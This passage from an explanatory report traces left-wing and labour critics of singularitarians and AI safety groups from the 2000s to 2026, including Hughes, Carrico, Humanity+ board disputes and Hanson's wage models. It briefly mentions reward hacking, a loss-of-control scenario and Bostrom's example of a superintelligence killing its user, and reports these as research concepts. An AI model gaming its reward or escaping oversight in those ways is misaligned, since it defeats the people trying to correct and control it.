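# Labour-focused critics of AI risk communities, from the 2000s to 2026

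## Who are the AI risk communities and their labour-focused critics?

Since about 2000, a changing group of people has argued that machines more intelligent than humans could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The earliest were a small, marginal group who called themselves singularitarians. They expected machines to overtake human intelligence and wanted to hasten that moment or make it safe. Their successors mostly work under the name AI safety, meaning research and advocacy intended to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and AI safety now has staff in governments and large companies. The two groups share people, institutions and arguments, and the term "AI risk communities" covers both.

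Over the same years, a looser group has judged both AI and the AI risk communities by their effect on workers' pay, power and conditions. These labour-focused critics include left-wing enthusiasts for technology, socialist journalists, trade unionists, and academics who study the people paid to prepare AI's training data. They complain that people who worry about superhuman machines have said little about who will own the machines, whose jobs they will replace, and who already does the poorly paid work behind them. Not all of these critics dismiss the danger of catastrophe, and a few take it as seriously as anyone in AI safety.

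### The basic ideas

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The idea is older than the communities that formed around it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and the better machine could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now means any rapid growth in ability from AI systems improving AI systems. The argument is weakest on speed, because progress could still be gradual after machines take over the design work if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

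In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the name "Singularity" to the moment when greater-than-human intelligence starts improving itself and humans stop directing history. Singularitarians took their name from his term.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at the category by sorting dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a genocide is a local, terminal one, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

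Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was a machine that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He classed even major global recessions as endurable, because humanity recovers from them, though he added that an endurable harm may still be very serious. Anyone who sorts harms by whether humanity could recover will put mass unemployment in a lower class than extinction, but a trade unionist has little reason to sort them that way.

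Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people want. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned expert assessment, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. According to the entry, those intentions may belong to developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The choice matters to labour-focused critics because a program that schedules shifts exactly as a manager wishes is aligned with the manager, whatever the staff think of it. The glossary also defines a "loss of control scenario", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Most people in the AI risk communities have this outcome in mind when they talk about misaligned superintelligence.

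### From the Singularity Institute to the laboratories

The oldest of the organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with nearly the opposite of its current aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's timeline, they wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It came to be called "alignment" more than a decade later.

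Yudkowsky also needed colleagues, and around 2001 he set up SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. The discussion there frustrated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he withdrew to do research, made less progress than he had hoped, and then set out to teach the habits of reasoning he thought AI safety researchers would need. From November 2006 he wrote on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 his posts there became the basis of a community site, LessWrong. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, then many core members left for their own blogs and for projects in the San Francisco Bay Area. This scattered network is usually called the rationalist movement.

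Academics at Oxford also worked on similar worries. Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in the late 1990s, set up the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 for an initial term of three years. Its staff wrote on extinction, forecasting, human enhancement and the control of advanced AI, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought to a general readership. By the institute's own account, its researchers helped start effective altruism, longtermism, AI alignment and AI governance. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

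Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good, brought money and recruits to the AI risk communities. It developed in Oxford around Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a share of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gave careers advice. In 2011 the two set up a joint parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Much of the early giving went to fighting global poverty. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, drew the movement towards AI risk. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small cut in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

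In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had come to form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Four practices held it together: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The community also received a sudden influx of money in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving afterwards.

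Mainstream computer scientists had meanwhile taken up the subject. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark event. A meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as having turned the philosophers' fears into an engineering agenda. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper was "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

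Some people who feared superintelligence decided to build advanced AI themselves, hoping to do it more safely than others would. DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021, founded by former OpenAI staff) all had founders who took the danger seriously. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces Sam Altman's founding of OpenAI to the same "doomer" writing that now motivates some of the company's fiercest opponents.

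Those opponents include PauseAI, which organises protests, and MIRI, which turned to public campaigning in 2023. Two open letters that year brought talk of extinction into mainstream news coverage. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI was founded to accelerate AI, but it now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody solves alignment.

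Not everyone who works on AI safety belongs to this lineage. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are ordinary problems in making software reliable. The search ended in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about extinction takes place, so the review covers the engineering side of the field better than the side concerned with extinction. It is still a good reason not to treat "AI safety" and "people afraid of superintelligence" as the same group.

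### The labour-focused critics

The first critics were technoprogressives, left-wing supporters of new technology within the transhumanist movement who held that public policy must share out its benefits. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued for a social-democratic transhumanism with public research funding, safety regulation and universal access to enhancement through health care. Technoprogressives have also favoured a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. They shared the singularitarians' hopes for technology but disagreed with them, often angrily and often on blogs, about markets, government and who would be left behind.

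Socialist writers and magazines mainly ask who would own a machine that can do most jobs and collect the income it produces. The American magazine *Jacobin* ran a long article on AI by the journalist Garrison Lovely as the cover story of its winter 2024 issue. He took the possibility of extinction seriously, blamed competition for profit for making it more likely, and criticised the left for not paying attention. Other socialists think that people who fear superintelligence are really afraid of corporations.

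Trade unions negotiate over AI as well as arguing about it. Their members want a say in whether employers introduce AI, protection against dismissal and surveillance, and a share of any financial gains from the technology. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms that limit how Hollywood studios may use AI in writing scripts. National federations, including the AFL-CIO in the United States and the Trades Union Congress in Britain, have pressed for legislation.

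Scholars of data work study labour already done by data workers, the people paid to label, rate, write or filter the material used to train AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names data workers alongside developers as the people who prepare training data. Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri described the low-paid online piecework behind many automated services in *Ghost Work* (2019). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, and its researchers have worked with data workers directly. Data work is an awkward subject for AI safety because companies depend on this kind of rating and filtering to stop their models producing harmful material.

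### Neighbouring critics, and people on both sides

Labour-focused criticism overlaps with AI ethics, the wider field of research and advocacy on present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of science, and much of it concerns biased data, opaque decisions and the people they affect. Exploited workers are one of several harmed groups that the field covers.

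*Whose Safety?* (2026) is a work of AI ethics that centres on anti-Blackness rather than labour. It relies on an argument by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that the ideas behind AI safety descend from eugenics. Gebru and Torres call those ideas the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A union negotiator could object to how a company uses AI without relying on that argument. But *Whose Safety?* also criticises AI companies for writing their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, and unions make much the same criticism of decisions in the workplace.

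Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. They sorted papers by keyword, which is imprecise, and by the same method 51% of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The study has no separate category for labour. Roytburg and Miller name the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms, as one source of tension between the fields. Engineers, for their part, complain that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model.

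Conservative and religious critics differ from most labour-focused critics, who do not object to the technology as such. In the 2000s the bioethicist Leon Kass and a network of Christian organisations opposed transhumanism because they thought it hubristic to remake human nature. Some fringe preachers included superhuman machines in their prophecies of the end times. Technoprogressives were allied with libertarian transhumanists against Kass for most of the 2000s.

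Several people fit on both sides. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute and, with Hughes, co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which became the technoprogressives' main organisation. In 2020 researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause" to share out exceptional profits from AI. Lovely wrote for socialists about a danger that most socialists had ignored. By 2026 unions and AI risk groups were signing a joint declaration.

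| Year | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good describes a machine that designs better machines |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom defines existential risk |
| 2004 | Hughes publishes *Citizen Cyborg* |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies open |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | Effective altruists set up the Centre for Effective Altruism |
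| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico; OpenAI opens |
| 2019 | Gray and Suri publish *Ghost Work* |
| 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute researchers propose the windfall clause |
| 2022 | FTX goes bankrupt and its Future Fund dissolves |
| 2023 | Two open letters warn of AI catastrophe; Hollywood writers strike |
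| 2024 | *Jacobin* puts AI on its cover; the Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | Unions and AI risk groups sign a joint declaration |

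## What did left-wing critics say about singularitarians in the 2000s?

The first left-wing critics of the singularitarians went to the same conferences as them, argued on the same mailing lists and for some years helped to run the same organisation. Hughes, the sociologist who wrote *Citizen Cyborg*, was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, the transhumanists' main membership body. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, counted Hughes as a friend and published on the website of Hughes's institute. Both men wanted a basic income and thought that many futurists worried far too little about who would gain from automation. They eventually quarrelled over whether anyone on the left should belong to the transhumanist movement.

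### Basic income and the jobless economy

Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, began with a letter that 34 left-wing intellectuals, calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The signatories included the Nobel-winning scientist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist Michael Harrington. They described three upheavals, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", or automation, and expected automation to put large numbers of people out of work permanently. "The traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken," they wrote. Because machines would still produce wealth, they argued, the country could afford to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it had a job.

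In 1965 the sociologist Daniel Bell wrote that automation was affecting only a couple of industries. He argued, reasonably, that anyone who blamed it for mass unemployment would have to show productivity and unemployment rising together across the whole economy. Hughes accepted the test and thought the United States met it in 2003. The country had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001, productivity had grown by almost 2% in a single quarter, and he wrote that none of the lost jobs were coming back. Two years around a recession are too few to show that. Hughes was wrong about total employment, which passed its 2001 peak in early 2005, but right about factory employment, which did not recover.

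For the longer view, he relied on Marshall Brain, a computer scientist who had founded the website HowStuffWorks. In his series *Robotic Nation*, Brain predicted that machines would take more than half of American jobs by 2055. Well-paid factory jobs were already giving way to minimum-wage service jobs, and Brain expected computers to take most of those too once they could understand ordinary speech. In his article *Robotic Freedom*, he proposed that the federal government pay every adult $25,000 a year. The payments would keep up demand for whatever the robots made, end poverty, and give people years to learn something robots couldn't do. The money would come from the extremely wealthy, a national investment fund, corporate fines and sales of public resources. Alaska was a precedent, since it already paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

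The Alaskan cheque was for $1,500. Brain's was nearly 17 times as large, and Hughes did not calculate that paying it to more than 200 million American adults would have cost over $5 trillion a year, more than twice total federal spending at the time. The cost doesn't refute the principle, because Brain was imagining an economy that robots had made much richer. But the policy would have had to wait for that economy, and Hughes wrote as though it were ready for 2003. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested a more gradual approach in his book *Robot*, taxing the robot industries and lowering the retirement age bit by bit until the pension began at birth.

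Hughes's main opponent in the column was the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked out what might happen to wages if people could copy human minds into computers. Hanson expected a very rich society in which ordinary people could live comfortably as long as they owned a few shares. Hughes mostly mocked this. The serious objection is that people buy shares out of wages or savings, and those with the least of either would be the first to need the dividends. Hughes also argued, with business owners in mind, that an economy cannot grow for long if nobody can afford to buy its products. According to the column, Hanson also thought that if some people did lose out, politicians would do better to tax the copied minds and give those people the proceeds than to ban the copies. Both men could therefore accept redistribution, but Hanson kept it in reserve for people who had failed to save, while Hughes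 wanted it as the main plan and wanted voters to decide on it.

### Carrico on "superlative" futurism

Two years later, Carrico (2005) made the same demand more forcefully in *Live Long and Prosper*, which Hughes's institute published. He called a basic income an "indispensable complement" to any championing of disruptive technology, and he also wanted universal health care and lifelong grants for education. He cited Brain to show that the demand concerned present-day automation, not a distant age of plenty. Carrico did not object to a few people having absurd fortunes, provided that the money did not bring them political power and that everyone else could still refuse a bad bargain. He thought a basic income would make this refusal possible, because people who could live without a particular job could negotiate its terms. He complained that privileged technology enthusiasts put such worries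 down to envy.

On his blog, Amor Mundi, Carrico was building a wider case against futurist movements as such, centred on a claim about the word "technology". In *Pragmatic Science, Not Priestly Science* (July 2007) and the posts around it, he argued that technology as a whole isn't doing anything, and certainly isn't accelerating. Weapons, medicine and transport each develop along their own path. Some kinds speed up, while others slow down or stall, and the supersonic airliner Concorde had stopped flying. At every point people decide what to fund, what to regulate and who gets to use the result. So nobody can simply be in favour of technology, and a person who claims to be, and leaves the politics out, has in effect left those decisions to whoever already makes them.

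Carrico also suspected that prosperous futurists were mistaking economic volatility for accelerating technical progress. He blamed the volatility on three decades of free-market policy, which had left most people insecure while a few grew richer. On Amor Mundi in February 2009, he listed automation alongside outsourcing and crowdsourcing as ways the wealthy capture more wealth, and described a basic income as the political intervention that would return some of it. He offered no figures for any of this. Brain similarly expected robots to concentrate wealth very quickly, but Carrico held that the concentration came from political choices and could be avoided.

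Carrico called his target "superlative" futurism, which promised superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. Each promise inflates existing work, such as writing software, treating disease or manufacturing goods, until it resembles one of the traditional attributes of God. Superabundance matters most to workers, because there is little point in fighting over wages, taxes or ownership now if machines are about to produce more than enough for everybody. In Amor Mundi's *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), Carrico accused futurists of expecting abundance to let them "circumvent the impasse of stakeholder-politics altogether", by which he meant the bargaining among everyone who stands to gain or lose from a new technology. Amor Mundi's *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) makes the broader complaint that people who set their hearts on an imagined future tend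 to disdain the actual struggles through which technology changes.

His evidence was a magazine reporter's account of the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 conference in Chicago. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told the reporter that ordinary people would not know what to do with eternal life, and that scientists should be free of ethical responsibility for their inventions. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity, opposed publicly funded universal health care and any regulation of new technology. The reporter noticed that poverty, pollution and war tended to be ignored. These quotations are damaging, but they come from two famous guests. One commenter, who had co-founded a life-extension group, found Minsky's remark repellent and challenged anyone to name another transhumanist who agreed with it.

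Carrico knew that the association, with almost 5,000 members, was small. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (Amor Mundi, 2007), he gave two reasons for writing about such groups. First, he argued that superlative ideas favour technical fixes and expert rule over structural reform, which suits powerful interests, so the ideas spread further than the number of believers would suggest. Second, he argued that extreme groups hold purer versions of what respectable commentators believe, so studying them can reveal something about mainstream views, much as reading Ayn Rand can teach something about ordinary free-market policy.

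### The quarrel of 2009

Early in 2009 Michel Bauwens, head of the P2P Foundation, which promotes cooperative production over the internet, asked Hughes whether transhumanism had any progressive interpreters. Hughes replied in *A progressive interpretation of transhumanist politics* that transhumanism was a branch of the Enlightenment and had inherited its split between a free-market wing and an egalitarian one. Technoprogressives belonged to the egalitarian wing, he wrote, and many of them enthusiastically supported a basic income. He described the singularitarians as a "millennialist" subculture that swung between naive optimism and fatalism.

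Carrico replied on his blog that Hughes had presented support for a basic income as characteristic of transhumanism and belief in the Singularity as marginal, when the reverse was true. He wrote that a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists advocated a basic income and a larger number would attack it ferociously as socialism, while an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the Singularity.

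The numbers reflected an older disagreement over whether people can form a movement around a technology without sharing a politics. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) began with the transhumanist Anders Sandberg's remark that transhumanism has no fixed political niche and that people attach it to the views they already hold. Hughes saw this as an opening for the left, which also needed allies against religious conservatives. Libertarians saw the appeal of an alliance too. *Trans-Human Expressway*, Reason's review of *Citizen Cyborg*, agreed that the century's main divide would be between transhumanists and their opponents, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded", and predicted that libertarians would win. Carrico thought the alliance itself was a mistake. If politics shapes technology, then socialists and free-marketeers who both say they support it do not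 support the same thing, and a movement that ignores the difference helps whichever side already has power.

Hughes did have data from the association's member surveys in 2003, 2005 and 2007. He later reported that across the three surveys the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2007, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive. At least the first two surveys do not support the two-to-one ratio. Hughes (2006) posted their results to a mailing list, in *Politics of the WTA*, to rebut a charge that the association was socialist. Grouping his rows gives these totals.

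| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Left (from US-style liberals to communists) | 35% | 38% |
| Libertarian, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |
| Other, or a future political system | 17% | 17% |

The left leads by about four to three in the first survey and about three to two in the second. A two-to-one ratio would require a much more left-wing result in 2007, or leaving out the European liberals, whom Hughes himself placed on the economic right. In 2006, when critics called the association socialist, Hughes stressed that left-wingers made up less than 40% of it. In 2009, when Bauwens asked about progressives, Hughes put them at 40 to 50%. Both figures may be honest, since the 2007 survey came in between, but his emphasis changed with his audience.

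The surveys also had limited reach. According to Hughes (2007), more than 1,100 people answered the first two, 45% of them in the United States, and the respondents had joined the transhumanist association and chosen to reply. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critic's report on the third survey, noted that 90% of its respondents were men. The association's members also poorly represent the smaller circle around the Singularity Institute, where the money for work on dangerous AI was going.

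The published table of political labels also had no question about basic income, the subject of Hughes and Carrico's argument. The closest evidence is the 16% who chose the technoprogressive label. If "many" of them supported a basic income, as Hughes wrote, its supporters were a minority of the members but considerably more than the handful Carrico said there were. Carrico had no survey and relied on his years of arguing with transhumanists online, which are good evidence about the most vocal of them.

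Carrico was closer to the truth about the Singularity. Reynolds reported that almost a third of the 2007 respondents expected emerging technologies to bring abrupt, cataclysmic change worldwide by 2040, which is a strong version of the belief. A few years later, in IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes reported a survey in which only a third of transhumanists, and 40% of technoprogressives, were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. So most of Hughes's own camp had some sympathy for the subculture he had called millennialist, although this is weaker than the "abiding preoccupation" that Carrico alleged.

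The Singularity Institute was open to discussing structural unemployment, and Brain gave a talk on it at a Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. But a reader of Carrico's blog, who had defended Brain online, wrote in early 2009 that the talk had stirred up overwhelmingly anti-government sentiment and that almost nobody else had pushed back. This is one partisan's impression, but it fits Carrico's guess about how a larger meeting of futurists would receive a basic income.

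### Thiel's money and the association's board

The magazine report on the 2007 conference mentioned that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, had recently given $4 million to the transhumanist cause. Based on this, Carrico predicted that money would flow to the parts of the movement that suited wealthy backers, and that left-wing transhumanists would turn out to have supplied "respectability, credibility, and cover" for the reactionary ones. The commenter who had co-founded the life-extension group objected that transhumanist organisations usually relied on many small donations.

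Tax records contradict that objection in the case of the Singularity Institute. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's filings by a sympathiser considering a donation, found that three large donors gave $323,000 in 2007: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The sympathiser had expected many small donors and admitted to being badly wrong. The institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its income over the past year was $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Hughes's description of Thiel as the institute's principal backer is therefore fair, though Thiel gave only $2,000 more than Zahra in 2007. Most of the reported $4 million must have gone elsewhere. Hughes also names Thiel as the main funder of the Methuselah Foundation, which works on ageing.

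In 2009 Thiel published an essay, quoted in io9's *Are Libertarian Futurists Stuck in the Nineteenth Century?*, declaring that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He blamed the growth in welfare beneficiaries and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he called "notoriously tough for libertarians". Prominent futurists argued about the essay that summer. Thiel explained his interest in AI differently. At that year's Singularity Summit, according to The New Atlantis, he said that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

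Hughes later wrote that libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, by then renamed Humanity+. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a promoter of self-governing cities at sea, and had since come to dominate the movement with Thiel's money behind them.

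The surviving notices from the time make it look less like a purge. Members voted from 12 to 15 January 2009. Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists the five winners as Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra. The association was an affiliate, and its voting members could take part. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder had seats for that year only. Dvorsky, LaTorra, Treder and Goertzel all had ties to Hughes's institute, and Goertzel was also the Singularity Institute's director of research.

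A year later the people Hughes had in mind did leave. His own institute, IEET (2010), announced that Nick Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years of service, and that Goertzel would chair the new board. The announcement doesn't mention a campaign or a defeat. Dvorsky gave up a two-year seat he had won halfway through the term, which suggests that he chose to go, though perhaps because he had lost the argument. One reader welcomed a formal "divorce" between a practical policy institute and a society for visionary futurism. Another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists over the years". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute among that month's candidates for the vacant seats.

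The other side's grievance was about policy. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), written during the first vote, complained that the association had become a cautious, middle-of-the-road body preoccupied with "policy, government, control". The writer wanted "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly", which is an ordinary reason to vote for different people. Bauwens (2009), a sympathetic outsider, had the opposite impression from Hughes. Four months after the election, Bauwens wrote in *trashing transhumanism* that the association was now mostly centre-left and no longer under the sway of extreme libertarians, as it had been ten years before.

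Control did pass from Hughes's circle to people with closer links to the singularitarians, and Hughes is a credible witness that a faction wanted this. He did not explain how Thiel's money would have affected a ballot open to any dues-paying member. Carrico's prediction was half right because, by Hughes's later account, the wealthy backers' side had won, but the left-wing transhumanists left, whereas Carrico had expected them to stay on as cover.

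### How the singularitarians replied

Michael Anissimov, who later became the Singularity Institute's media director, was the most persistent of the singularitarians who argued with Carrico. In July 2007 he wrote that beings more intelligent than humans would find better ways to run a sustainable civilisation, such as manufacturing without waste, solar panels in space and fusion power, and would build them faster than people could. Carrico answered that people already had enough intelligence for most of their shared problems, and that the obstacle was the short-sighted politics of those in power, which a cleverer machine would not remove. Both overstate their case, because a cheap enough invention can shrink a political fight by leaving less to fight over, but somebody still decides who gets the invention and who pays.

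The two returned to this in August 2009, when Amor Mundi quoted a post in which Anissimov embraced all three superlative goals. Anissimov wrote that achieving any of them would greatly improve life for everyone on Earth, and that a technology has to reach someone before it can reach everyone. Carrico replied that Anissimov either meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, which nearly everyone supports without joining a movement, or meant something at odds with how those fields actually work. This reply didn't address the point about early users, which Carrico had once half accepted. His 2005 programme allowed a case for letting rich or reckless volunteers try new treatments first and find the faults, but he insisted on public provision so that everyone else would get the treatments too.

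Others objected that Carrico never addressed whether the danger was real. The commenter who had co-founded the life-extension group imagined him at the first atomic bomb test, declaring that the bomb couldn't work because it would be convenient for militarists. The bomb would go off anyway, the commenter wrote, since it obeys "the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric". This was a strong reply, because an idea can be useful to the powerful and still be true. But Carrico also ignored the danger because he regarded superintelligent machines as fantasy, so his dismissal depended less on his political argument than it seemed to.

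The most careful answer came from a commenter who signed as "Utilitarian", below Amor Mundi's *Superlative Summary* (2007), the post in which Carrico had collected his criticisms. Utilitarian agreed that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists, that enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing neglected politics, and that a "post-scarcity economy" was radically unlikely. But Bostrom had convinced Utilitarian that reducing existential risk mattered more than near-term welfare. If the disagreement came down to that, it was about values, and no evidence about technology would settle it.

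A second commenter thought this invited fanaticism and quoted Bertrand Russell, who held that when a mistake would be disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian answered that this rule would forbid nearly all political activity, because one person's effort almost never has an even chance of changing a policy. That's a fair point, and it applies to campaigners for a basic income too. But Russell's example was the burning of heretics. He was worried about people who harm others for a doubtful cause, which is different from wasting a donation.

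Both opponents and allies complained about Carrico's manner. He called his opponents "Robot Cultists" and their leaders would-be gurus, and they accused him of name-calling. Treder, an ally on many questions, told him that he had needed about ten readings to understand one sentence, and that more people would agree with him if they could follow him. Carrico said that his prose got worse when he tried to simplify it. Anne Corwin, a friendlier reader, suggested that some of what he saw as elitism was only the manner of people who had grown up with interests nobody around them shared. Another commenter replied that the charges were meant literally, and cited malignant narcissism, L. Ron Hubbard and Mao. Such diagnoses gave singularitarians an easy reason to ignore the argument about wealth and automation. Bauwens regretted Carrico's "rhetorical excesses" but still thought the political critique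 was worth reading.

In 2007, Hughes's institute also published *In Defense of Superlativity*, a reply to Carrico by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco. Carrico answered the same year on Amor Mundi with *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense*.

By October 2010, according to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010), Anissimov was scolding transhumanists who waited for technology to solve every problem merely by existing. Carrico had been complaining of the same passivity for years. Some of the criticism seems to have influenced Anissimov, or else he had reached the same conclusion by himself.

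There was much less movement on wages and ownership. A singularitarian who joined the February 2009 discussion on Carrico's blog laughed at the phrase "wealth-capture", and wrote that extreme redistribution had no chance of becoming law and that technology was a better way to help the poor. The commenter's examples were windmills that people could build from common materials and a workshop machine that could make its own parts. The claim about redistribution was a sound forecast of American politics in 2009. But the windmills addressed poverty in places short of machinery, while Brain and Hughes had been asking about people whose employers would have plenty of it.

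## Why did early AI risk writers set wages and ownership aside?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both considered what thinking machines would do to workers. Hanson, the economist whose plan for living on dividends Hughes mocked in 2003, had predicted in 1994 that the machines would drive wages down towards subsistence, but he treated ownership as something people could mostly arrange for themselves in advance. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought the machines would rescue or kill everybody before wages fell that far, and that ownership would stop mattering.

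### Hanson's collapse in wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learn to write an equally intelligent program from scratch. He expected the copy, which he called an "upload", to behave as the original person would. One of his examples was an upload who works as a contract lawyer. If a second copy of her could earn more than it needed to live on, she might well agree to let somebody make one. The copy could even borrow to buy its computer and repay the loan out of its fees. She would go on agreeing until fees fell to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Every other contract lawyer would then have to match her price or leave the trade. A few capable uploads with frugal tastes could set the wage for whole professions this way, and investors would seek them out as the likeliest to repay their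 loans. Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers', since early uploads would lack good bodies, and that guess has held up well.

Hanson expected total wealth to rise even so, and thought that people who spread their own wealth evenly across types of asset, including shares in the firms lending to uploads, would gain more from the shares than they lost in wages. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and property, look for ways to sell part of their future wages, and otherwise save more. He expected that some people would not diversify and would "later demand that politicians fix their mistake". But he also wrote that most wealth consists of people's ability to work, and in 1994 a worker such as a cleaner had no way to sell a share of her future pay.

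On 30 September 1998, Hanson told a transhumanist mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had finally done the formal economics. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is the fuller version. In his simplest model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and everything else, such as factories and education. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines clever enough to replace them. Employers pay a worker whatever one more worker would add to output.

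At first nobody buys intelligent machines because they cost too much. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually an intelligent machine costs less to use than a worker earns, and from then on no employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs. The machine's yearly cost is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling, because the owner forgoes interest on the money and the machine loses value.

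Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. His figures imply that wages grow by 2.8% a year before intelligent machines arrive. Suppose a machine able to do a typical job costs $400,000, the interest rate is 5% and a worker in that job earns $36,000.

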